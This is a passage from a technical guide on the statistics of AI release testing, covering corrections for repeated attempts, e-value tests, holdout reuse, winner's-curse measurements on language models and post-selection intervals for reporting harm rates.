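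Holm's method compares the smallest of ten p-values with 5%/10, the next smallest with 5%/9, and so on until one fails. *ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026) uses it to approve substitute datasets that researchers have tested on one sealed set of records, and proves that it remains valid under any dependence between the results. Holm's method still requires the best candidate to pass at the 0.5% level, as dividing the 5% equally among the ten would, so it helps only a developer who wants to approve several.

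Zhang and colleagues simulated a library of 100 candidates, each with a loss of 0.0205 against a tolerance of 0.02, and tested each one on 2,048 items. Without a correction, releasing any candidate that passed a 5% test led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the error level by 100 reduced this to 3.0%, and the fixed order and the choice on development data also kept to the 5% target. The candidates were independent, which nearby checkpoints are not, and they barely exceeded the tolerance, as in the subgroup simulation. The 97.5% is thus close to a worst case for how often errors occur, but candidates further above the tolerance would do more harm if released.

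### Further attempts with fresh prompts

When a model fails a test and the developer retrains it and tests it again with new prompts, the calculation is the same as for several candidates. If twenty versions are each exactly at the limit, at least one passes the bound rule about half the time. Cho and Sun (2026) prove a general version in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*. If the chance of a misleading pass is at least $c>0$ at every attempt, whatever happened before, then the chance of at least one within $T$ attempts is at least $1-e^{-cT}$, so a misleading pass is certain if the number of attempts is unlimited.

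An error budget prevents this. The developer sets a total for all attempts and gives each attempt a share in advance, so that the shares never add up to more than 5%. If the number of attempts is unknown, each share can be half the previous one. With 400 fresh prompts each time, this gives:

| Attempt | Error level | Most harmful answers allowed | Chance that a 3% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
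| 1 | 2.5% | 11 | 46% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 10 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.625% | 9 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.3125% | 8 | 15% |

A developer who submits a 3% model every time passes within three attempts 73% of the time. The same model would pass a single test at the 5% level, using all 1,200 prompts, 97% of the time. Several small attempts are therefore a poor way to test a model that was safe from the start, but they make sense when the developer expects each failure to show how to improve the model. The budget has to cover every attempt. A developer who starts a new budget whenever a model gets a new name has no guarantee over the whole series.

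Passing the test doesn't certify later versions either, even if the developer trains them in the same way. Mahato and Dhungana similarly point out that one adequate dataset doesn't show that the program that generated it is reliable. To certify the program, they generate many datasets independently, test them all on the same records, and subtract an allowance for bad ones that pass by luck. In a simulation where 95% of datasets were adequate and the evidence for each was moderate, this method certified the program 64.2% of the time, compared with 5.6% when they had to approve each dataset individually. An AI developer could do the same for a training recipe, but would have to train the model many times, which is affordable for small fine-tuning runs but hardly for large ones.

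A different correction is needed if the developer leaves the model unchanged and wants to add prompts. Suppose the tester checks the result after every 80 prompts, up to 400, and releases the model as soon as the result is at least 1.645 standard errors below the limit. By the normal approximation, a model exactly at the limit then passes about 13% of the time, instead of 5% with a single check. *Group-sequential tests* correct this by fixing the number and timing of the checks in advance and using stricter cut-offs. For five equally spaced checks with the same cut-off, that cut-off has to rise from 1.645 to about 2.12 standard errors. The tester can stop early if the result is clear but can't add a sixth check if the fifth narrowly misses the cut-off.

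### E-values and always-valid tests

An *always-valid* test lets the tester check the results after every prompt and continue for as long as she likes. It usually relies on an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis, at odds that are fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis is true. The more money the gambler has, the stronger the evidence against the hypothesis.

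To test the hypothesis that a model's true rate is 5% or more, the tester starts with $E=1$ and updates it after each answer:

$$E\leftarrow E\times\frac{0.97}{0.95}\ \text{ if harmless},\qquad E\leftarrow E\times\frac{0.03}{0.05}\ \text{ if harmful}.$$

A harmless answer increases the money by about 2% and a harmful one reduces it by 40%. If the true rate of harmful answers is 5%, the average factor is $0.95\times\frac{0.97}{0.95}+0.05\times\frac{0.03}{0.05}=1$, so the bet is fair. At higher rates, the average factor is below 1.

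The tester releases the model if $E$ ever reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, an unsafe model has at most a 5% chance of being released. This holds because no strategy for stopping a fair game can raise the gambler's expected money above 1. If the gambler stops as soon as the money reaches 20, the expected amount is at least 20 times the probability of getting there, so that probability can't exceed 1/20.

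This freedom makes the test stricter at any particular point. After 400 prompts, a model with 12 harmful answers passes the ordinary bound rule, but its e-value is only about 7. Reaching 20 by that point requires ten harmful answers or fewer. A model with 13 harmful answers has an e-value of about 4, but the tester may carry on, and another 76 harmless answers in a row would raise it to 20. A model that gives harmful answers 3% of the time needs about 615 prompts on average to pass, though roughly one run in ten takes more than twice that many.

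The betting factors above suit a model at 3%, but $E$ would barely grow for a model at 4%, which is also safe. If the developer retrains the model, the tester has to start again with $E=1$ and a share of the error budget. Carrying over the earlier value of $E$ would test whether *all* the versions are unsafe, and evidence against that doesn't show that the latest one is safe.

Cho and Sun apply e-values to releasing single outputs rather than models. In their experiment, a coding model writes ten programs in succession for each task, and a stopping rule determines whether to release the current program or continue. The rule uses only the number of visible tests a program passes, out of 30, while 70 hidden tests determine whether the program is correct. They compare each visible score with those of 170 wrong programs that scored well. A perfect score is weak evidence that a program is correct,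 with a p-value of 0.146, because 24 of the wrong programs also had one. The e-value accumulates this evidence over successive programs.

They report results for 30 tasks that the model never solved, where any release is an error, and for 148 tasks that it solved at least once. The target error rate for the first two rules is 10%.

| Stopping rule | Released on unsolved tasks | Released on solved tasks | Wrong programs among those released on solved tasks |
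|---|---|---|---|
| E-value | 0% | 77% | 0% |
| Same p-values, one step at a time | 0% | 0% | none released |
| Model's confidence | 77% | 78% | 12% |
| Stable score | 23% | 93% | 3% |

The e-value rule clearly does better than the heuristics, but 30 unsolved tasks are too few to estimate its error rate very precisely. It made no errors on those tasks, which gives an exact 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the error rate, just under the target.

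The guarantee also assumes that, whatever has happened so far, the next wrong program will score no better than a random one from the pool. One reported task shows how this can fail. All ten programs were wrong, but each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests, so the e-value grew by a factor of 1.185 each time and reached 5.5 after ten steps. At that rate, it would have passed the threshold of 10 at the fourteenth step, and the procedure would have released a wrong program. A model that repeats the same mistake adds no new evidence, but the calculation counts every repetition. An AI developer would have the same problem if a tester kept adding reworded versions of prompts that the model already handled well.

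### Further attempts with the same prompts

Good test prompts are expensive, particularly when experts have to write them, so developers have an incentive to reuse them. Reuse is risky because each new candidate may depend on what the developer learned from earlier results. How much this matters depends on how much the tester reveals.

If the tester reports only that a candidate failed, the developer's second candidate can depend on that failure but on nothing else about the prompts. The developer could therefore have chosen it before the first test, as the model to submit if the first one failed. The same is true of each later candidate, so the candidates effectively form a fixed list, and dividing the error level among them works exactly as before. For ten attempts at the 0.5% level, about 1,240 prompts, reused for every attempt, give a 3% model an 80% chance of passing each time. Using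 fresh prompts for every attempt would require the same division and 12,400 prompts in total.

Reporting the number of harmful answers makes the list of possible candidates much longer. If there are 50 possible reports, the developer might prepare 50 different second candidates and 2,500 different third ones, one for each pair of earlier reports. Three attempts then involve 2,551 possible candidates, and this method needs about 2,700 prompts for its guarantee instead of about 920. If the developer reads the transcripts, the possible candidates become too numerous for the method to be useful, and the tester should treat those prompts as development data. Testing the next candidate on fresh prompts lets the tester disclose everything after a failure, which the developer often needs to fix the model.

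*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes a reusable holdout method, based on an algorithm called Thresholdout, that reveals more without using up the data so quickly. In a release test, the developer would have full access to one set of prompts, and the algorithm would keep another hidden. When the developer submits a candidate, the algorithm compares its harm rates on the two sets. If they agree to within a noisy threshold, it returns the rate on the developer's own set, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden prompts. If they disagree, it returns the rate on the hidden set with some random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

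The noise provides *differential privacy*, meaning that replacing any one guarded prompt would hardly change the probabilities of the answers. The developer therefore can't learn enough about individual prompts to tune a model to them. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper in the same line of work, cites a result by Russo and Zou that limits the average error by how much information the output reveals about the data. This result generalizes the idea of counting the possible reports.

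Blum and Hardt's Ladder (2015) is simpler and was designed for machine-learning competitions with a public leaderboard. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The error of the best published score grows very slowly with the number of submissions. But it falls only with the cube root of the number of test items, so halving it takes eight times as many items rather than the usual four. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, so a developer whose candidate doesn't improve on it learns little about that candidate.

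Nissim, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization*, calculate what reuse costs when an analyst can choose each question after seeing the previous answers. Let $k$ be the number of questions and $\varepsilon$ the largest acceptable error. The number of items needed, up to constants and logarithms, is

$$\frac{k}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for exact answers},\qquad \frac{\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ for answers with suitable noise}.$$

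Going from one attempt to a hundred multiplies the required test set by 100 if its size grows in proportion to the number of attempts, and by ten if it grows with the square root. There is also a proof that no method relying on this kind of guarantee can do substantially better than the square root. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes the same square-root relation in reverse, saying that the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows with the square of the holdout's size. That paper's own method gives only yes-or-no answers.

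These penalties assume the worst case, an analyst who is trying to be misled, and most developers will do less damage by accident. Teams sharing one test set should still be careful. Nissim and colleagues construct a small group of algorithms that each protect the data almost perfectly but offer no useful protection together. Differentially private methods avoid this failure because their privacy losses add up predictably. For a release decision, reporting only pass or fail is probably the most practical way to reuse a test set, since it keeps the ordinary test and needs only a stricter error level.

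### Measurements on language models

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect of repeatedly using the same items to choose between versions of a model's instructions. A language model rewrote its own instructions four times per round, scored the rewrites on a small set of items and kept the best one if it beat the current version. After up to 20 rounds, Hu and Tang compared the final score with accuracy on 600 items not used in the selection. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' requests (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

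The main study, which was planned in writing beforehand, covered four combinations of model and task, each run eight times. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the score rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

The overstatement was also large when there was little left to improve. They restarted the loop from an instruction that already worked well, and tested GEPA, a program that searches for better instructions, starting from its own best result. The gains are in percentage points:

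| Method and task | 16 items: reported gain | 16 items: real gain | 256 items: reported gain | 256 items: real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With 256 items, the overstatement was only 1 to 2 points, but this is still a large part of some reported gains. Each average comes from four or five runs, so the figures are rough. Sixteen items is also far too few for a release test.

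The stricter statistical tests that Hu and Tang tried inside the loop did not improve the final models. Requiring a rewrite to be significantly better at the 5% level lowered real accuracy on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two models they tested, because it rejected many useful changes. Choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points below the simple rule on average, a difference within the noise. These results don't count against a strict release test, which serves a different purpose. During development, a wrongly accepted change lowers quality a little, and later rounds may correct it. The final test on separate data can protect against releasing an unsafe model.

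A small separate set removes the average bias but doesn't give a precise result. Scoring the first and the current instruction on 64 untouched items reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. With an error that size, a developer could detect that a 25-point gain is mostly illusory but couldn't distinguish a 3% harm rate from a 6% one.

Choosing among checkpoints produced a much smaller overstatement. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 fine-tuning runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each, mostly on mathematics. They split the test items in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half and compared it with the last checkpoint of the same run. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to select it and 0.05 points better on the other half, with an interval from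 −0.22 to 0.34 for the latter.

The formula for correlated candidates predicts a small bias here, because the halves had at least 250 items and checkpoints from one run are usually much alike. Ten independent candidates with 70% accuracy and 660 items would, roughly, give a bias of about 2.7 points. Still, the 1.3 points that disappeared were nearly the whole apparent gain. Choosing a checkpoint with separate validation data didn't clearly beat using the last one either. With about 300 validation examples, the average gain on 60 mathematics runs was 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35.

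These are accuracy figures, and harm rates may vary more between checkpoints, for example if late training weakens a model's refusals. If they don't, a developer can keep the last checkpoint, which loses almost no accuracy and leaves only one candidate to certify.

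## Reporting performance after the decision

Once a developer has released a model, users and regulators want to know its harm rate. The score from the release test tends to understate that rate, because the model was released only if its score was low enough. When the 6% model passes the point rule, its score is on average 1.7 points too low, and the ordinary 95% upper bound (with a known standard error) is at or above the true rate in only 75% of cases. Several methods give a more reliable number, and they differ in how much new data they need and how much the developer must know about the decision.

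### A fresh test set

The simplest method is to draw new prompts after the decision, run the released model on them and publish the ordinary score and bound. The new answers had no influence on the release, so selection can't bias them. This works for any model and any release rule, even an unwritten one.

The developer shouldn't pool the old answers with the new ones. When the 6% model passes the point rule, on average 4.3% of its first 400 answers are harmful, compared with 6% of its next 400, so the pooled score averages 5.2%. The developer should also commit, before seeing the fresh result, to publishing it. If it publishes only fresh scores below 5%, the fresh test becomes a second release test, and the published scores are as biased as before.

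A fresh bound above the limit doesn't mean the release was a mistake, since even the 3% model fails the bound rule 42% of the time with 400 prompts. The developer needs about 790 prompts to bring the bound within one percentage point of this model's score.

### Dividing one data set

A developer who can't get more prompts can split the existing ones before making the decision. It could use 200 of the 400 prompts to decide and publish the result from the other 200, which then work like a fresh test set. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the choice made on the first half can be as informal as the analyst likes. The developer could read every transcript in that half and change the release rule, and the bound from the second half would still be valid.

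Splitting makes both the decision and the report less precise. By the normal approximation, going from 400 prompts to 200 raises the 6% model's chance of passing the point rule from 20% to 28% and widens the margin between its score and the upper bound from 2.0 to 2.8 points. Splitting also wastes some information, because the report ignores the first half even when the decision was clear enough to need little of the data.

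*Data thinning* divides the information in a score by adding random noise, so it works even for someone who has the score but not the individual answers. Let $Y$ be the score and $\sigma$ its known standard error. Draw a random number $e$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and form

$$Y_{\text{decide}}=Y+e,\qquad Y_{\text{report}}=Y-e.$$

If the score is 3.0% and the random noise $e$ is 0.7 points, the developer bases the decision on the sum, 3.7%, and the report on the difference, 2.3%. When the score and $e$ are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance of the sum and difference is $\sigma^2-\sigma^2=0$. If the score and $e$ are also normal, the sum and difference are independent. Each has variance $2\sigma^2$, the same as a score computed from half the prompts.

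The developer can also divide the information unequally between the decision and the report. To give the decision a share $\varepsilon$, the developer adds noise with standard deviation $e\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$ to the score used for the decision, where $e$ is the score's standard error. The developer then subtracts the same noise, rescaled to a standard deviation of $e\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$, from the score used for the report. With a standard error of 1.19 points and an 80% share for the decision, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points in the decision and 2.4 points in the report.

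Thinning requires the right distribution and, if that distribution is normal, a known standard error. If the true standard error differs from the one used to draw $e$, the two versions are correlated and some of the selection bias returns. The decision-maker also mustn't see $Y$ itself. A simpler version for counts of harmful answers needs no standard error. Someone who knows only that 12 of 400 answers were harmful can randomly split 12 "harmful" and 388 "harmless" labels into two groups of 200, and the groups are independent if the original answers were.

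*Data fission* is a more general method in which the two parts may be dependent. The analyst makes the decision on one part and then uses the distribution of the other part given the first. Neufeld and colleagues explain that fission can handle some data that thinning can't, such as single yes-or-no outcomes. They add that the calculations can be difficult and that standard software doesn't do them.

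### Intervals from the truncated distribution

If the developer has already decided using all the data, it can still correct the bound, provided that it knows the exact release rule. Under the point rule, a passing score follows a normal distribution cut off at the threshold $c$. The *truncated interval* uses this distribution in place of the full one. For a score $y$, the 95% upper bound is the true rate $\theta$ at which

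$$\frac{\Phi\left(\frac{y-\theta}{\sigma}\right)}{\Phi\left(\frac{c-\theta}{\sigma}\right)}=0.05.$$

The left side is the probability that a model with true rate $\theta$ scores $y$ or less, given that it passes. Suppose the standard error is fixed at 1.19 points, the threshold is 5% and the released model scored 3.0%. A model with a true rate of 5.5% would have a 34% chance of passing and a 1.8% chance of scoring 3.0% or less, so about one in twenty of its passing scores would be this low. The bound is therefore about 5.5%, whereas the ordinary bound is 4.96%.

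The same distribution also gives a corrected estimate, the true rate at which half of the passing scores would fall below the observed score.

| Score | Ordinary 95% bound | Corrected estimate | Truncated 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 3.0% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| 4.0% | 6.0% | 4.5% | 8.4% |
| 4.5% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 13% |
| 4.8% | 6.8% | 9.5% | 26% |

The truncated bound has 95% conditional coverage. For the 6% model, it is too low only when the score is below 3.2%, while the ordinary bound is too low for any score below about 4.0%. But the truncated bound is often very loose, exceeding 12% in half of the cases where the 6% model passes.

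The bound grows so quickly near the threshold because a very unsafe model can pass only with a score just below it. If $\theta$ is far above $c$, the distance between a passing score and the threshold is roughly exponential with mean $\sigma^2/(\theta-c)$. Setting the probability of a distance of at least $c-y$ to 5% gives

$$\theta\approx c+\frac{\sigma^2\ln 20}{c-y}=5+\frac{4.2}{5-y}$$

in percentage points. Halving the distance to the threshold therefore doubles the amount by which the bound exceeds it, and a score of 4.9% gives a bound of about 47%.

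The approximation also shows why the average bound is infinite. Passing scores have roughly constant density right up to the threshold, and the average of $1/x$ over an interval starting at zero is infinite. Neufeld and colleagues cite a general proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that intervals conditioned fully on the selection have infinite expected length.

A harm rate can't exceed 100%, and the standard error of a model at 26% would be much larger than 1.19 points. An exact calculation that allows for both also gives very high bounds near the threshold. With 12 harmful answers in 400, the conditional bound under the point rule is 5.4%. With 18 it is about 50%, and with 19, the most the rule allows, it is 100%. A developer that expects many scores near the threshold should plan to use fresh prompts or change how it makes the decision.

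### Randomised selection

The bound is much lower if the developer adds a little noise to the score before comparing it with the threshold but uses the original score for the report. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, half the standard error of the score. If the original score is 4.8% and the model passes, the conditional 95% bound is about 10% instead of 26%. If the noise's standard deviation equals the standard error, the bound is about 8%.

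The noise helps because it removes the sharp cutoff in the original scores. A model that scores 5.3% can pass if the noise is favourable, so passing scores don't all cluster just below 5%, and a score of 4.8% is weaker evidence of a very high true rate. Noise of 0.6 points has a modest effect on the decision, raising the 6% model's chance of passing from 20% to 23% and lowering the 3% model's from 99% to 97%.

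*Data carving* achieves the same thing without artificial noise. The developer makes the decision with 200 of the 400 prompts, then reports on all 400 using the distribution of the full score given that the first half passed. This is mathematically the same as adding noise of one standard error. Carving uses more information than splitting, which discards the first half, but it requires working out the conditional distribution for each release rule.

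Neufeld and colleagues simulated a program that divided 200 observations into groups with similar outcomes, and compared several methods of computing intervals for the group averages. Fully conditional intervals were often extremely wide when the groups hardly differed, but their median length was shorter than that of intervals from splitting or thinning when the differences were large. For groups of equal quality, randomised selection gave shorter intervals than splitting or thinning.

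Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, randomise the choice of the best few of many candidates. They draw a set of $k$ winners with probabilities that increase exponentially with the set's total score, instead of always taking the $k$ highest scores. Because they set these probabilities themselves, they can calculate the conditional distribution of each winner's score without describing every data set that would have led to the same choice.

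The developer sets an acceptable loss $q$ in selection quality, measured relative to the spread of the scores, and $q$ determines how random the draw is. With ten candidates and one winner, the chosen candidate's score is on average at most $q$ times the spread below the best score. In a simulation with normal data, truncated intervals were almost six times as long as the randomised ones. Splitting the data gave intervals of roughly similar length but led to much worse choices.

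Some developers will dislike deciding releases partly at random, though chance already affects the decision through the draw of test prompts. They must make the random draw for the release decision only once, preferably with a random number that someone else supplies. If a developer redraws until its favourite model passes, it has used a different selection rule, and the published bound is wrong for that rule.

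### Hybrid intervals

The hybrid intervals of Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey avoid extreme bounds without changing the decision. In the running example, the first step is a very cautious ordinary bound, such as the 99.5% bound (the score plus 2.58 standard errors). The second step is the truncated bound, computed on the assumption that the true rate is below the cautious bound. This assumption can be wrong 0.5% of the time, so the second step uses an error level of about 4.5% instead of 5%. With several candidates, the cautious bounds must hold for all of them at once.

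The hybrid bound can never exceed the cautious bound. It is 5.4% for a score of 3.0%, and 7.9% instead of 26% for a score of 4.8%. However, it no longer guarantees coverage among released models. If the standard error stays at 1.19 points, the hybrid bound is too low 7% of the time when the 6% model passes. A model at 8% would pass only 0.6% of the time, but when it did, the bound would be too low 86% of the time. The hybrid bound therefore gives poor protection to a developer concerned about rare releases of very unsafe models.

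The intervals can also be too wide. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared corrections for experiments in which a company deploys the better of two treatments. They found the hybrid procedure more stable than resampling methods, but its intervals were wide enough to contain the true value more often than necessary. An overly wide interval can lead a manager to reject a change that would have helped.

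### Shrinkage towards a group mean

Shrinkage uses the scores of comparable models to estimate how much of a good score is luck. Suppose a developer has tested twenty similar models, their scores average 5%, and the standard deviation of the scores is 1.7 points. The variance of the scores is then 2.89, of which 1.42 comes from test noise, so the remaining 1.47 estimates the variance of the true rates. The shrunken estimate is

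$$\text{group mean}+B\,(\text{score}-\text{group mean}),\qquad B=\frac{1.47}{2.89}=0.51.$$

For a new model that scores 3.0%, the estimate is 4.0% and the 95% bound is 5.4%. For one that scores 4.8%, the estimate is 4.9% and the bound is 6.3%. These bounds are slightly too narrow because the calculation assumes that the group's mean and variance are known.

The estimates don't become extreme near the threshold, because the calculation doesn't use it. As in the earlier argument about Bayesian posteriors, the developer learns from the group how rare very good and very bad models are. The developer therefore needs no record of the release rule, but the group must include the models that failed. If it contains only released models, its mean and the shrunken estimates are too low.

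The guarantee is an average over the group. If the true rates follow a normal distribution with this mean and variance, 95% of the bounds are correct. But when a 6% model passes, the bound is correct only 66% of the time. This is worse than the ordinary bound, because shrinkage assumes that 6% models are less common than models near 5%. Shrinkage suits a developer that tracks accuracy across many similar releases, but it is much harder to justify for a model trained in a new way.

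### Shortlists and e-values

A developer may want to compare a shortlist of models on the whole distribution of some measure, such as response time, instead of on its average. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) provides a method that lets the developer choose the shortlist in any way, using all the data, and then draws a band around each model's distribution. The method keeps the false coverage rate below a chosen level $\delta$, counting a band as wrong if it misses any part of the true distribution.

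The standard band has a half-width of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of measurements. To allow for selection, Farzaneh and Simeone replace $\delta$ with a much smaller number. They obtain it by converting p-values into e-values, which remain valid under arbitrary selection. The band must be wider when the developer keeps a smaller share of the candidates.

The experiment used 43 configurations for generating answers from one language model, which had to turn questions into database queries. Each trial used 50 measurements per configuration and shortlisted the 30 configurations with the lowest average loss. The new method guaranteed a lower loss than splitting the data did, whether 60%, 70% or 80% of the data was used to choose the shortlist.

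That comparison favours the new method because all three tested splits reserve 40% or less of the data for the evaluation. When the developer keeps 30 of 43 configurations and the false coverage rate is 10%, the new method's bands are narrower only if splitting reserves less than about half of the data. With an even split, the half-widths are practically the same, at about 24.5 percentage points, though the new method still has the advantage of choosing the shortlist with all the data. If the developer keeps only one of the 43 configurations, splitting gives narrower bands whenever it reserves more than about 30% of the data.

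The method is therefore more useful for exploring a shortlist than for certifying a single release. It isn't precise enough for a simple harm rate with a 5% limit, because even without a correction for selection, a 95% band of this kind from 400 answers extends 6.8 percentage points on either side. The method also assumes independent measurements and covers only one measure at a time.

### SIREN for tuned language-model systems

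Many developers leave the model unchanged and use a program called a tuner to search for better instructions or examples to put in its prompt. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN for reporting the performance of such a system. It works as follows:

1. The tuner finishes its search, and the developer freezes a shortlist of configurations.
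2. The developer takes a separate pool of test items and repeatedly splits it in half, ten times in the main experiments.
3. In each split, one half determines a weight for each configuration, with more weight for higher scores. The other half gives the weighted average score.
4. SIREN averages the results over all the splits. To compute an interval, it randomly reweights the test items, which allows for each item's effect on both the scores and the weights.

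The guarantee is conditional on the finished search and the frozen shortlist, so the interval doesn't show how well the tuner would perform if the developer ran it again. The estimate also describes performance when the developer picks a configuration at random according to the weights, but most developers would deploy the one with the highest score.

This difference greatly affects the results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law with two tuners and four search budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. They compared each reporting method first with SIREN's target and then with the method's own target. The table gives the average absolute errors in percentage points.

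| Reported number | Error against SIREN's target | Error against its own target |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score on the whole pool | 1.85 | 0.22 |
| Winner on one half, scored on the other | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| The same, averaged over ten splits | 1.30 | 0.56 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Judged by SIREN's target, the highest score looks badly inflated, and it correctly shows whether tuning beat the default configuration in only 109 of the 176 cases, compared with 167 for SIREN. Most of that gap arises because the two estimates assume different ways of deploying the system. SIREN's weights in these experiments are nearly equal. For example, two configurations with 40% and 30% accuracy get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. SIREN's estimate is therefore close to the shortlist's average, which is lower than the score of its best configuration.

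The last column doesn't show that the highest score is free of the winner's curse either. To calculate each method's own target, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues treated accuracy on the pool as the true accuracy, so if the winning configuration did better on those questions by chance, the excess counted as true accuracy. Their simulations are more informative because the true values are known. With 50 equally good configurations and 500 items, the highest score was 4.3 points too high on average, and its nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 49% of the time, compared with 94% for SIREN's intervals.

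In one check on questions that SIREN had not used, its estimate was 0.66 points higher than the accuracy of the same random rule. The check covered only one model and one subject, so it gives only a rough idea of the error. A developer that already knows which configuration it will deploy doesn't need SIREN, because it can score that configuration on the separate pool and publish the ordinary interval. SIREN is more useful for comparing tuners or search budgets, where the developer cares about the whole shortlist.

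### Rerunning the selector

The truncated interval requires an exact release rule, but many decisions don't follow one. If an automated selector, such as an AI coding agent, analysed the results and recommended a model, the developer may be able to work without an exact rule by running the same selector on many altered versions of the data and recording how often it makes the same recommendation.

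Let $s(t)$ be the share of reruns in which the agent recommends release when the score is $t$, and let $f_\theta(t)$ be the density of the score for a model with true rate $\theta$. The probability of a score of $y$ or less, given release, is then

$$\frac{\int_{-\infty}^{y}s(t)\,f_\theta(t)\,dt}{\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}s(t)\,f_\theta(t)\,dt}.$$

The upper bound is the $\theta$ at which this probability equals 5%. Suppose the agent recommends release in 84% of reruns at a score of 4.4%, in half at 5% and in 16% at 5.6%. It then behaves like the point rule with 0.6 percentage points of added noise, so a score of 4.8% gives a bound of about 10%. The bound would be 26% if the developer wrongly assumed a strict 5% cut-off, and 6.8% if the developer ignored the selection.

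This can require many runs. Estimating a share near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 runs, so doing so for twenty possible scores would take 2,000. Neufeld and colleagues note that simulation-based approaches to conditional inference are usually quite inefficient. The developer also has to preserve the exact agent, its instructions and its tools, and the altered data must look realistic enough for the agent to treat them like the original. If a manager overruled some of the agent's recommendations, the reruns reproduce only part of the decision.

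### Choosing a method

No correction is best for every purpose, because developers can mean different things by the error in a winner's score. Berman and colleagues separate three quantities. Suppose candidate A has a true harm rate of 3% and candidate B has a true rate of 4%, but B scores 2.5% and wins. B's score is 1.5 points lower than its own true rate, an error that Berman and colleagues call the *selective* winner's curse. It is 0.5 points lower than the true rate of the best candidate, which they call the *global* winner's curse. The *regret*, the harm caused by choosing B instead of A, is 1 point. In general,

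$$\text{selective curse}-\text{global curse}=\text{regret}.$$

Berman and colleagues used simulated experiments with two treatments to compare corrections for the bias in the winner's estimate. *Cross-fitting* chooses the winner on one part of the data and scores it on another, then swaps the parts and averages the results. The *bootstrap* correction resamples the data repeatedly to estimate how much selection inflates the winner's score, and subtracts that amount. The table gives their recommendations by the size of the true difference between the treatments, measured in standard deviations of individual outcomes.

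| True difference | To estimate the winner's own value | To estimate the best treatment's value | To choose a treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Makes no difference |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Uncorrected scores |
| Large (0.8) | Uncorrected score | Uncorrected score | Uncorrected scores |

Uncorrected scores are best for choosing a treatment because regret depends only on which treatment wins, so it makes sense to use all the data to make that choice. A correction can even lead to worse decisions because removing bias usually increases the variance of an estimate. A company comparing a new treatment with its current one may then be unable to tell whether the new one is better. Berman and colleagues therefore match the correction to the manager's goal. They also developed another procedure for confidence intervals because the resampling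 methods depended too much on their settings.

The number published for a released AI model should usually estimate that model's own true rate. Cross-fitting may not do this when the two parts of the data favour different candidates, because the average then describes neither candidate. Users need an upper bound as well as an estimate, and the choice of bound depends mainly on how much the developer knows about the selection and whether it can get new data.

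| What the developer knows about the selection | Fresh data | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Anything or nothing | Enough for a useful bound | Fresh test set with the ordinary bound |
| The decision is still ahead, with no fixed rule | None | Split the prompts, or thin the score |
| The decision is still ahead, with a fixed rule | None | Add known noise to the decision, or use data carving |
| Exact rule, score well inside the passing range | None | Truncated interval |
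| Exact rule, score close to the threshold | None | Hybrid interval, if coverage on average is enough |
| Shortlist chosen in any way from a known set of candidates | None | Bands based on e-values |
| Frozen shortlist from a tuner, with a random choice at deployment | Separate pool of test items | SIREN |
| Automated selector that the developer can run again | None | Estimate the selection probabilities from reruns |
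| Unknown rule, but full records of many similar models | None | Shrinkage, with the group stated |
| Unknown rule and no comparable models | None | No valid bound; publish the score as the one that led to release |

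## Selecting subgroups for release or restriction

A developer can release a model to some users and not others. It might open a chatbot only in the languages where it scored well, or restrict it in the language where it scored worst. Because the developer chooses these groups by their scores, the selected scores are distorted in the same way as the score of the best of several candidate models.

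### Opening the languages that pass

Suppose a chatbot serves 20 languages and its true rate of harmful answers is 6% in each, above the limit of 5%. The tester runs 400 independent prompts per language. A developer who requires every language to pass (an intersection-union test) will practically never release this model, because all 20 scores would have to pass by chance. But a developer who releases the model in each language that passes the point rule gives it 20 separate chances. Each language passes 17% of the time, so the developer releases the model in three or four languages on average (the normal approximation gives four) and in at least one in 98% of tests. The
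released languages have an average score of 4.3%, although the true rate in each is 6%.

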